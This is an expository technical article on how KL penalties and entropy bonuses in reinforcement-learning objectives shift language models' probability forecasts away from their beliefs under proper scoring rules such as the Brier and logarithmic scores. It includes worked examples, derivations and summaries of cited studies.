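# How KL penalties and entropy bonuses bias probability forecasts trained by reinforcement learning

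## Scoring rules, reinforcement learning and the two penalties

Developers can train a language model to forecast by asking it about future events, waiting for the outcomes, and rewarding each probability it gave with a numerical score. They use proper scoring rules, which give the highest average reward when the model reports the probability that its information supports. Developers often add a second term to the reward, either a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the version it started from, or an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in its answers. Either term can change which probability gives the highest average reward.

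The test set in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "Will Apple launch an iPhone SE on February 19?" Suppose the news supports a probability of 85 percent, but the starting version of the model usually answered 65 percent (both figures are invented). With a KL penalty, training can settle on 81 percent. The expected score is still highest at 85, but the training algorithm maximizes the score minus the penalty, which peaks at a lower probability. If the starting version had leaned toward 95, the same penalty would have pulled the answer above 85.

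### Scores that reward the truth

A forecaster's belief, q, is the probability of the event given the information the forecaster has. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about whether a language model has an inner life. The report, p, is the probability the model gives. Hedging means reporting a probability closer to 50 percent than the belief, such as reporting 81 percent when the belief is 85 percent.

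The worry that a score might reward hedging is older than computers that forecast. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of the day tempted weather forecasters into "playing the system", that is, announcing something other than what they thought would happen. The remedy was to score probabilities by their squared error. For a yes-or-no question with outcome y, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier reward is

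−(p − y)²

Under the Brier reward, a report of 70 percent scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which gives a report of p a reward of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) otherwise, so the same report scores −0.36 or −1.20. The Brier reward never falls below −1, whereas the logarithmic score is negative infinity for a report of zero on an event that then happens.

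Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition. A scoring rule is proper if the expected score, computed with the forecaster's own belief, is at its highest when the report equals the belief, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier reward passes the test. The event happens with probability q, so the expected reward is

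−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −p² + 2pq − q
= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The second term does not contain p, so the report does not affect it. The first term is zero when p = q and negative otherwise. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting its belief q, and a report that differs from q by b lowers the expected score by exactly b².

Small errors barely lower the expected score because the loss is the square of the error. With a belief of 85 percent, an honest report scores −0.1275 on average and a report of 81 percent scores −0.1291, a difference of 0.0016. An error of 20 points would lower the average by 0.04, twenty-five times as much. The expected score is almost flat near the honest report, so adding a term with even a gentle slope there shifts the report that maximizes the total. On any single question, chance affects the score far more than a four-point error does, since the honest report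 scores −0.0225 if the phone appears and −0.7225 if it does not. The logarithmic score behaves much the same way. The same four-point error lowers its average by about 0.0055. For a small error b and a belief q, the loss is roughly b²/(2q(1 − q)), so it again grows with the square of the error, and it grows faster for beliefs near 0 or 100 percent.

Brier's own example shows the same arithmetic for ten occasions, three of them with rain. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20 percent every time would have scored 0.44, where lower is better. The gap of 0.02 is twice the square of the 0.1 difference between the forecasts because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score that most recent papers report for yes-or-no questions. The sign convention also varies, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper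 scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most of the newer literature treats the score as a loss to minimize.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across many forecasts. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. Researchers often measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error: they sort forecasts into bins, take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a model says 81 percent whenever its belief is 85, and its beliefs are themselves calibrated, then the events it gives 81 percent will happen 85 percent of the time, a gap of four points. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Someone who says 30 percent every day, in a place where it rains on three days in ten, is calibrated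 but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A strictly proper score rewards that distinction as well as calibration.

### Policies, KL divergence and entropy

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded responses more likely. In Turtel and colleagues' runs, a response is written reasoning followed by one probability, and the reward is the Brier reward. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the responses it may produce.

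In a simplified example, a model can give only two answers to the iPhone question, "0.65" and "0.85". Before training, it writes "0.65" 80 percent of the time. This starting version, usually kept as a frozen copy, is the reference model. After some training, the model writes "0.85" 80 percent of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model:

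KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / ref(x)]

where the sum runs over all responses x. It is the average, over the responses the trained model gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For the reversed proportions that is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼, or 0.83. A policy that always wrote "0.85" would stand at ln 5, or 1.61, and one identical to the reference model at zero. The measure is hard on answers that the reference model rarely gave: had "0.85" been a one-in-a-hundred answer before training, always giving it would cost ln 100, or 4.61.

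Real responses run to many tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual shortcut, in which the trained model writes a response, both models assign log-probabilities to its tokens, and the difference serves as an estimate of the divergence. The penalty thus covers every word of the reasoning as well as the number at the end. (Lambert calls this quantity the reverse KL; *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, has the same formula under the name forward KL.)

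Entropy measures how random a policy is, without reference to any other model:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) ln π(x)

The 80–20 policy and the reference model both have an entropy of 0.50, because entropy depends only on the proportions, not on which answer has the larger share. An even split would have the maximum entropy for two answers, ln 2, or about 0.69. A policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, even if that answer is "0.50", which expresses the most uncertainty possible about the event.

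### The full objective

Put together, the quantity that training maximizes is

expected score − β · KL(π ‖ ref) + α · H(π)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model, and α sets how strongly it rewards randomness. Either may be zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses an objective of exactly this form to train models that make and catch errors in mathematical reasoning. Turtel and colleagues include both terms when training forecasters.

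The two-answer model is enough to show the conflict. The table gives calculated values for a belief of 85 percent, no entropy bonus, and β = 0.0144, chosen to make the result match the opening example.

| Policy | Average report | Expected Brier reward | KL | Entropy | Reward minus β · KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model ("0.85" 20% of the time) | 0.69 | −0.1595 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.1595 |
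| "0.85" 80% of the time | 0.81 | −0.1355 | 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.1475 |
| Always "0.85" | 0.85 | −0.1275 | 1.61 | 0 | −0.1507 |

The honest policy has the best score, but the 80–20 policy earns more reward once the penalty is subtracted. Eliminating the remaining 20 percent of "0.65" answers would raise the score by 0.0080 and the penalty by 0.0112. To the nearest percent, no other mixture of the two answers beats the 80–20 policy, whose reports average 81 percent. An entropy bonus would also put the honest policy at a disadvantage, since a policy that always gives one answer earns no bonus.

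The two extra terms are closer relatives than they look. Let the reference model be uniform, choosing among N possible responses with equal probability. Then ref(x) is 1/N for every x, and

KL(π ‖ uniform) = ln N − H(π)

Since ln N is a constant, penalizing this divergence with coefficient β is the same as paying an entropy bonus with coefficient β. (For the 80–20 policy the divergence is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19.) The identity is a staple of reinforcement learning, found in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) and still in use in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It also works in the other direction. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, splits the ordinary KL penalty into a reward for text that is likely under the reference model and an entropy bonus. Applied to the full objective, the split gives

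expected score + β · (average of ln ref(x)) + (α + β) · H(π)

so a run with a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, whether or not anyone has added one by name.

### Why trainers add the penalties

Trainers have reasons to keep the extra terms even though they can distort an honest forecast. According to Lambert, when training for reward changes a model too much, it can repeat text, switch languages, or write fluent mathematics with absurd answers. As of 2026, the most popular safeguard was a KL penalty toward a reference model. Turtel and colleagues trained forecasting models with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, but without further guardrails, one model still switched between Chinese and English mid-sentence and left phrases unfinished. The two terms were not sufficient protection, so the team added a filter that deducts reward for gibberish.

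Korbak argues that the KL penalty not only keeps text readable but also prevents the policy from collapsing onto the single response with the highest reward. Maximizing reward alone causes this collapse even if the reward is perfect and the search for good responses is flawless. Korbak considers this a defect of the objective itself, because a language model should remain a distribution over varied text. For forecasts, the argument seems only half right. Varied reasoning may be useful, but collapse onto the correct probability for each question is desirable. Korbak allows that in some tasks, such as translation, one might care only about the best output. However, the KL penalty discourages collapse in both the reasoning and the forecast.

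Another reason for the KL penalty applies more to chatbots than to forecasters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the penalty partly to keep summaries similar to those its reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgments, had learned from. The reward model's scores could not be trusted on summaries unlike those. A forecaster scored on actual outcomes avoids this problem because its score doesn't come from a reward model.

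Entropy bonuses encourage exploration. A model that settles early on one kind of answer stops producing alternatives it might learn from, and *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) adds the bonus to its comparison methods for this reason. The bonus is awkward for language models because it pulls them toward a uniform policy, which would choose every token at random and produce gibberish. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) questioned the use of uniform references when there are very many possible actions.

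The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are both optional. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence, with a Brier term in the reward and no KL penalty.

### What properness covers

Properness is a property of the score alone, but the training objective also includes the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a proper score stays proper when one adds a quantity that depends only on the outcome, because the forecaster cannot influence it. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus depend on what the model outputs and how often, not on the outcome, so this result does not cover them.

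Meteorologists often use skill scores, which measure a forecast's improvement over a baseline such as the historical frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Damani and colleagues found a related problem in their own reward, which adds a point for a correct answer to a score for stated confidence. The sum works as intended with the Brier score but not with the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, so the model is rewarded more for the wrong answer.

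Adding a penalty makes the scale of the score matter. Waghmare and Ziegel treat a score and twice that score as equivalent, since the same report maximizes both. With a penalty, doubling the score has the same effect on the best policy as halving both β and α. Brier's original score is twice the modern version, so a trainer who switches from the modern version to the original without changing the coefficients halves the relative strength of both penalties.

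## What the forecast is and whose belief it should match

The forecasters described so far write a probability as text. A language model can also give a yes-or-no forecast in two other ways, and the KL penalty and the entropy bonus do not affect all three in the same way.

### Three carriers of a forecast

A model can give a forecast in three forms. A written forecast is a probability, such as "0.73", that the model samples as text. A directly scored probability is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes", which the trainer reads off and scores with the Brier reward. A sampling frequency is the share of "yes" answers when the model is asked the same question many times. In this third form, the model only ever answers "yes" or "no", and the trainer rewards each answer.

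On the iPhone question, a model could convey 85 percent by writing "0.85" every time, by assigning a probability of 0.85 to "yes", or by answering "yes" in 85 samples out of 100. A directly scored probability and a sampling frequency can come from the same policy, and the difference lies in what the trainer rewards. The Brier reward scores the number 0.85 and can be higher for it than for 0.95, whereas a reward for single answers is calculated without the frequency behind them. If the model reasons before answering, the directly scored probability and the frequency also differ, because the first follows one particular piece of reasoning and the second averages over all the reasoning the model could have produced.

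### Rewarding single answers

Suppose the trainer pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says "yes" with probability π(yes) then earns on average

π(yes) · q + (1 − π(yes)) · (1 − q) = (1 − q) + π(yes) · (2q − 1)

This is a straight line in π(yes), so its highest point lies at one end. For any belief above 50 percent, the best policy always answers "yes", so beliefs of 51 and 99 percent produce the same policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) explains that training reaches this policy because each answer's update grows with how often the model already gives it, so once one answer is more frequent, its lead widens.

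A KL penalty bends the line. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the short derivation. Differentiating the penalized reward with respect to each response's probability, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives

ln π(x) = ln ref(x) + r(x)/β + constant

where r(x) is the expected reward of response x. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" has expected reward q and "no" has 1 − q. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:

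logit π(yes) = logit ref(yes) + (2q − 1)/β

Here logit p means ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the belief is 70 percent and the reference model says "yes" half the time. With β = 1, the trained model's log-odds of "yes" are 0.4, so it says "yes" 60 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the log-odds are 4, and it says "yes" 98 percent of the time. The table gives calculated frequencies for this reference model, assuming that training finds the exact optimum.

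| Belief | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| 70% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 69% | 83% | 99.97% | 100% |

The frequency of "yes" matches the belief only by coincidence. Matching a belief of 70 percent requires β = 0.47 and matching 90 percent requires β = 0.36, so no single coefficient works for both questions. A reference model that favors one answer adds another error. If it outputs "yes" only 20 percent of the time, then with β = 1 a belief of 70 percent produces a frequency of 27 percent.

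With a proper score, the optimal written forecast or directly scored probability already matches the model's belief, and a KL penalty moves it away. But when the forecast is how often the model samples each answer, and the reward is for correct answers, only the penalty keeps the model from giving the same answer every time. An entropy bonus has the same effect, since it is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference.

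By the formula, the best frequency lies strictly between 0 and 1 for any positive β and a reference model that sometimes gives each answer. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is inevitable regardless of entropy regularization. They later allow that a carefully tuned KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse, which fits the formula better. Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often the model gives that answer, which leads to frequencies proportional to reward. In theory this suits forecasting, because with expected rewards of q and 1 − q, the calculated frequency of "yes" is exactly q. Their experiments were on other problems, including grid worlds and molecule design.

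Results about right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics also do not always carry over to forecasting. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when each response is already valid or invalid, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to valid responses as β shrinks, so it keeps the reference model's variety among right answers. When the event lies in the future, however, the model can respond only to the expected reward, and the policy concentrates on the more likely answer as β shrinks. It keeps the reference model's mix of answers only at a belief of exactly 50 percent, where both answers have the same expected reward.

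### Preference matching

The argument that a KL penalty distorts the proportions of a model's answers, even when the reward is flawless, comes from research on human preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption is that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. The paper's goal is "preference matching", which means the model gives each response in proportion to e^r. If 70 percent of people prefer a suggestion of coffee to one of tea, the model should suggest coffee 70 percent of the time.

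A model trained only to maximize reward would not match people's preferences, because it would always give the majority's choice, even if the majority were only 51 percent. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the trained model's odds are people's odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If people favor coffee 70 to 30 and the reference model favors it 80 to 20, the trained model suggests coffee 90 percent of the time. If the reference model instead favors tea 80 to 20, the trained model suggests coffee 37 percent of the time (both calculated). In general, the trained model matches people's proportions only if β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Earlier work had attributed skewed answers to reward models that were too simple or overfitted. Xiao and colleagues showed that the bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and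 that replacing the KL divergence with other f-divergences does not remove it. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the reference model almost never gives one of two responses, so the trained model hardly gives it either, however many people like it.

They then worked out which extra reward would leave no bias. Let R(π) be a term that depends on a response's probability. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must have the same value for every response, and preference matching requires r = ln π + constant. Substituting one into the other gives a differential equation whose solution is

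R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only a constant on average, and the average of −ln π is the entropy. The unbiased choice is an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1 and no reference model.

That version produced poor text. For OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, where lower is generally better) was 2,344, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. One response from the larger Llama-2-7B degenerated into repeating the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues suspected that the cause was the enormous number of meaningless token sequences, on which the reward model is unreliable. Their working method therefore applies the entropy term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and a KL term to the rest.

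They tested it on a public dataset with 112,000 training examples of human preferences. For pairs of responses, they measured the divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, a reported gain of 29 percent, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, a reported gain of 41 percent. The Llama result used β = 1 and the OPT result used β = 0.1. With these settings swapped, the best results in their tables amount to gains of 13 percent for Llama and 24 percent for OPT. In the Llama run with the 29 percent gain, average response length also rose from 108 to 254 and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64, while entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the method is built around an entropy bonus. The theory identifies a real bias, but in these experiments the method only partly corrected it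 and had side effects.

Preference matching does not carry over directly to forecasting events. It works because the reward model has already learned the log-odds of human choices. With a reward for correct answers, the average reward for "yes" is q, not ln q, so under an entropy bonus with coefficient 1, a model that believes "yes" is 70 percent likely answers "yes" 60 percent of the time, the same figure as in the table. To get 70 percent this way, the trainer would have to reward "yes" with ln q and "no" with ln(1 − q), which requires knowing q beforehand.

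Later papers disagree about the cause. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 it raises people's odds to the tenth power, so an 80 percent majority gets 99.9999 percent of the answers. They give the entropy part of the penalty its own coefficient, and setting it to 1 leaves the odds unchanged, apart from any lean in the reference model. (They also say that Xiao and colleagues did no experiments in a generative setting, which overlooks the OPT and Llama runs.) *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with the term "preference collapse" but uses it for training without a KL penalty, whereas they used it for training with one. Both complaints fit the formula, because a large β preserves the reference model's lean, a small β exaggerates the majority, and removing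 the penalty is the limit as β goes to zero.

Two of these groups also measured calibration, using the probabilities that models assign to the answer letters in multiple-choice tests. Slocum and colleagues found that direct preference optimization, which has the same theoretical optimum as KL-penalized training, made a model's calibration worse, and that a stronger entropy term restored it. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured calibration errors of 14 to 20 percent in preference-trained models and argued that preference collapse had spread to multiple-choice answers. Neither training method rewarded the letter probabilities with a proper score. Overconfidence is expected when training rewards whole answers, so these results are weak evidence about models that learn to write probabilities for a Brier reward.

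### Three senses of belief

Whether a reported probability departs from the model's belief depends on what "belief" means. It could mean the best probability given the prompt, which contains the question and any news supplied with it. It could mean the best probability given what the model has since gathered or reasoned. Or it could mean whatever probability the network represents in its activations.

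The belief q is the best probability given the prompt and the evidence gathered, because this is the report that a proper score rewards most. An article found by searching can add evidence, since it may contain facts that the prompt lacked. Reasoning helps the model work out what its information implies, but it adds no information about the event, because the model produces it from what it already has. If the prompt quotes a leak from an Apple supplier and the reasoning overlooks it, the leak still counts toward q. The score depends only on the report and the outcome, not on the model's internal probability. A network might represent 85 percent and write 81, but showing this would take measurements inside the network.

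*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise for a forecaster that does its own searching. It defines three forecasts: the ideal forecast given everything published by the forecast date, the best forecast given the articles the model retrieved and any notes it kept from earlier dates, and the forecast the model reports. The information gap is the distance between the ideal and best forecasts, and the reporting gap is the distance between the best and reported forecasts. With the Brier reward, both gaps are squared differences, and on average they add up to the reported forecast's total shortfall in score relative to the ideal forecast.

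Suppose the model cannot distinguish between two equally common kinds of case, and the full record supports a probability of 95 percent in one kind and 75 percent in the other. The best forecast from what the model has found is 85 percent. If it reports 81 percent, the information gap is 0.10², or 0.0100, and the reporting gap is 0.04², or 0.0016. Their sum, 0.0116, equals the average of 0.14² and 0.06², the squared distances from the report to the two full-record probabilities. The equality is exact because 85 is the average of 95 and 75, and it requires that nothing the model reads reveals the outcome.

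The reporting gap includes more than errors in choosing the final number. Ye and colleagues don't count the model's reasoning as part of the evidence, so misreading an article it found also adds to the gap. Nobody can observe either gap directly, because the two ideal probabilities are unknown. To see which had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles retrieved before and after training, then changed the model and the articles one at a time. Training had improved both the model's searching and its use of what it found.

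### Where the KL cost falls

The KL penalty divides along similar lines. A response consists of reasoning z followed by a report p, and its probability is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the report given that reasoning. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the trained model's responses gives the chain rule:

KL(π ‖ ref) = KL(π(z) ‖ ref(z)) + average over z of KL(π(p | z) ‖ ref(p | z))

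The first term penalizes reasoning differently from the reference model, and the second penalizes writing different numbers after the same reasoning. For a model that searches, the queries count as part of z. The retrieved articles add nothing to the penalty, because the search engine's response to a query doesn't depend on which model sent it.

In the two-answer model from the iPhone example, raising the share of "0.85" from 20 to 80 percent gave a divergence of 0.83. That divergence can come from the reasoning or from the number that follows it. Suppose the reference model reasons optimistically 20 percent of the time and writes "0.85" exactly when it does. The trained model then has to reason optimistically more often, and the whole 0.83 comes from the change in reasoning. If the reasoning is always the same and only the number varies, the whole 0.83 comes from the number.

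Reasoning usually contains far more tokens than the report. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if training substantially changes a fixed fraction of the reasoning, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. But tokens that have the same probabilities under the trained and reference models add nothing to the penalty, so even in a long response the penalty can still be concentrated on one number.

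The two stages also interact. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when a policy makes several decisions in a row, the best penalized policy has the same exponential form at every step, with the immediate reward replaced by the value of continuing as well as possible. In forecasting, a line of reasoning therefore gains probability if it leads to a good score with little further penalty. The penalty thus favors reasoning after which the reference model would already give a forecast that scores well.

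A KL penalty can therefore do damage at either stage. By penalizing unfamiliar queries, it can leave the model with less evidence, so even an honest report reflects a poorly informed belief. It can also move the report away from a well-informed belief by penalizing unfamiliar numbers. Both can happen at once, and the final score alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

### When the reasoning ends at 70 percent and the report is 0.6

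Suppose a model's reasoning ends with "about 70 percent" and it then reports 0.6. The 70 percent is also just text the model produced, so it may not be the model's belief, and the lower report may not be hedging. If the evidence supports 70 percent, the report is wrong and loses 0.01 in expected Brier reward. If the evidence supports 60 percent, the report is right and the reasoning is wrong. If it supports 85 percent, both are wrong, and Ye and colleagues' method would count the full 25-point difference as reporting gap, without separating the 15-point error in the reasoning from the further 10-point drop in the report.

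Most models presumably repeat the number they have just argued for, so a KL penalty toward such a model favors agreement between the reasoning and the stated number. Suppose the evidence supports 60 percent but the reasoning says "about 70 percent", after which the reference model writes "0.7" 95 percent of the time and "0.6" the other 5 percent. With these invented proportions, the exponential formula implies that the trained model writes "0.6" more often than "0.7" only if β is below 0.0034. Above that, the penalty keeps "0.7" more common, in agreement with the mistaken sentence. The penalty could cause a mismatch if the reference model itself habitually wrote a lower number than its reasoning supported.

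The 0.6 may also be sampling noise, one draw from reports that average 0.7. To check, one can have both the trained model and the reference model write the final number many times after the same reasoning. If both usually write 0.6, the tendency was there before training. It also may not be an error. If, over many cases with this combination of reasoning and report, the events happen 60 percent of the time, then the reports are calibrated and the miscalibration is in the reasoning.

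## How far a penalty moves a probability that is scored directly

A directly scored probability is the simplest case to analyze because one number, p, describes both the forecast and the policy. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus therefore depend only on p, so we can calculate how far each moves the best report from the belief q.

### The reward "correct minus stated probability"

In 2026, several groups released models that take a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and return a probability for each answer without writing anything. They are called "typed decision models" or "System One models". TypeSafe, which developed the first of them, Jev, calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the details. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes an open reimplementation by Anthony Maio. During training,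 the model samples one answer from its probabilities. The trainer assigns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the probability the model gave to that answer.

Suppose the model gives "yes" 70 percent and the event happens. A sampled "yes" earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and a sampled "no" earns 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Both rewards raise the probability of "yes". If the event doesn't happen, "yes" earns −0.7 and "no" earns 0.7, and both rewards lower the probability of "yes". When the belief is also 70 percent, upward pushes of 0.3 come 70 percent of the time and downward pushes of 0.7 come 30 percent of the time, so they cancel and the report stays at 70 percent.

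The same cancellation follows from the mathematics. Policy-gradient training multiplies the reward of each sampled answer by the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely fastest. Let pₐ be the probability of answer a, and let cₐ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The average update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

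The first step uses the identity pₐ∇ln pₐ = ∇pₐ. The last expression is half the gradient of the negative Brier score in its original form. For a yes-or-no question, the original score is twice the modern one, so the average update is exactly the gradient of the Brier reward.

This result depends on the update treating the reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains p. The average of "correct minus stated probability" is not a proper score, because for a belief q it is highest at p = q/2 + ¼, halfway between the belief and 50 percent. A trainer who maximized it directly would turn a belief of 90 percent into a report of 70 percent (calculated).

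*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) compared this reward with supervised training, in which the model sees the right answer to every question. After 200 supervised warm-up steps, a model with 1.4 billion parameters sampled 32 answers per question and learned only from their rewards. On 10,027 test questions from classification, reasoning and reading benchmarks, it was right 71.7 percent of the time, against 72.0 percent with supervised training throughout, and its expected calibration error was 0.076 against 0.093. But it gave a definite answer to 21.6 percent of the unanswerable questions, against 17.5 percent with supervised training. The experiment shows that the reward can train usable probabilities. The reinforcement-learning objective had neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, so the remaining calibration error must have had other causes.

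Antunes and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is appropriate when the trainer sees only the outcome of the action taken. If a court document is routed to one office, for example, the trainer learns whether that office was right, but not which other office would have been. When the model forecasts an event, the outcome shows whether "yes" or "no" was correct, so the trainer can differentiate the Brier reward directly and avoid the noise of sampling answers. Reinforcement learning and direct differentiation have the same best report, and a penalty with a given coefficient moves that report equally far under either method.

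Laya, an open decision model, adds random noise to the raw scores behind its probabilities and rewards the noisy forecasts with proper scores. Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, found that this recipe was 2.5 to 3.0 points less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy training, mainly because of how it rescales rewards. As part of this rescaling, Laya subtracts the average reward of the four noisy forecasts it draws per question, which shrinks the average gradient of the score to three quarters of its size. A separate KL term would keep its full size, so it would be a third stronger relative to the score. With Gan and colleagues' 32 samples, it would be only about 3 percent stronger. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, also use 32 samples per question to estimate the expected Brier reward from a single observed outcome.

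### A formula for any proper score

Gneiting and Raftery showed that every proper score corresponds to a convex function G. For a yes-or-no question, the expected score of reporting p when the belief is q equals

G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

Here G(p) is the average score of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. The whole expression is the height at q of the tangent to G at p. Because G is convex, it never falls below its tangents, so no report can score more than G(q) on average, and reporting q achieves this. For the Brier reward, G(p) is −p(1 − p), and for the logarithmic score it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

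The derivative of the expected score with respect to p is G″(p)(q − p), because the two G′ terms cancel. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent condition from the rewards for the two outcomes. In the notation used here, raising the report slightly gains G″(p)(1 − p) per unit of increase if the event happens and loses G″(p)p if it does not. For a belief q, the expected gain equals the expected loss only when p = q.

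Now add a term λf(p), where f is any smooth function of the report and λ is its coefficient. The total is highest where its slope is zero:

G″(p)(q − p) + λf′(p) = 0

which rearranges to

p − q = λf′(p)/G″(p)

The shift grows with the slope of the added term and shrinks as the curvature of the score, G″, increases. The reported probability moves in the direction that increases the added term. Since p appears on both sides, the equation usually has to be solved numerically, but when λ is small, replacing p with q on the right gives a close approximation.

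The formula assumes that the added term is smooth. Under the Brier reward, a penalty of λ|p − p₀|, which has a corner at p₀, moves a report by λ/2 toward p₀, or all the way to p₀ if the belief is within λ/2 of it. The formula also assumes that the best report is not at a boundary. If software caps reports at 99 percent, a belief of 99.9 percent produces a report of 99 percent whatever the slopes are.

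A further assumption is that the forecast does not affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies forecasts that influence what they predict, where a proper score can favor an inaccurate forecast even without a penalty. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the event's true probability by a tenth of a point. The forecast that maximizes the expected Brier reward can then be 90 percent when the resulting probability is 86 percent (calculated).

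Finally, the formula describes the result of complete training, as if the model could set p separately for every question. Real models share parameters across questions and stop training after a limited number of steps. Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that curvature matters in practice too. They trained three small language models to answer questions and state their confidence, using several rewards that would all have produced the same honest confidence with complete training. Some of these rewards have curvature that rises with the stated confidence, so they penalize overstatement more than understatement. Models trained on them were generally less overconfident than models trained on rewards whose curvature falls. One model on one mathematics dataset was an exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers.

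An added term f causes no bias at the belief q if it is flat there, because f′(q) is zero and p = q still satisfies the equation. The entropy bonus is flat only at 50 percent, and a KL penalty is flat only where the belief equals the reference model's probability. Only a constant is flat at every belief, so any smooth term that varies with the report will shift at least some forecasts.

Formatting penalties are a more useful exception. Ye and colleagues deduct reward for malformed answers and calls to nonexistent tools, but deduct nothing from valid responses. They prove that the best policy under the combined reward still has the best possible forecasting score, as long as some policy with that score passes all the format checks. The deduction can change the course of training without changing the best probability.

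### Solving for the entropy bonus and the KL penalty

For a yes-or-no forecast, the slope of the entropy is −logit p, where logit p is again ln[p/(1 − p)]. The curvature of the Brier reward is 2 everywhere, and that of the logarithmic score is 1/(p(1 − p)). Substituting these into the formula gives, for an entropy bonus with coefficient α,

Brier reward: p − q = −(α/2) · logit p
Logarithmic score: p − q = −α · p(1 − p) · logit p

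Above 50 percent, logit p is positive and the report falls below the belief, while below 50 percent the report rises above it. The entropy bonus therefore causes hedging in a directly scored forecast unless the belief is exactly 50 percent.
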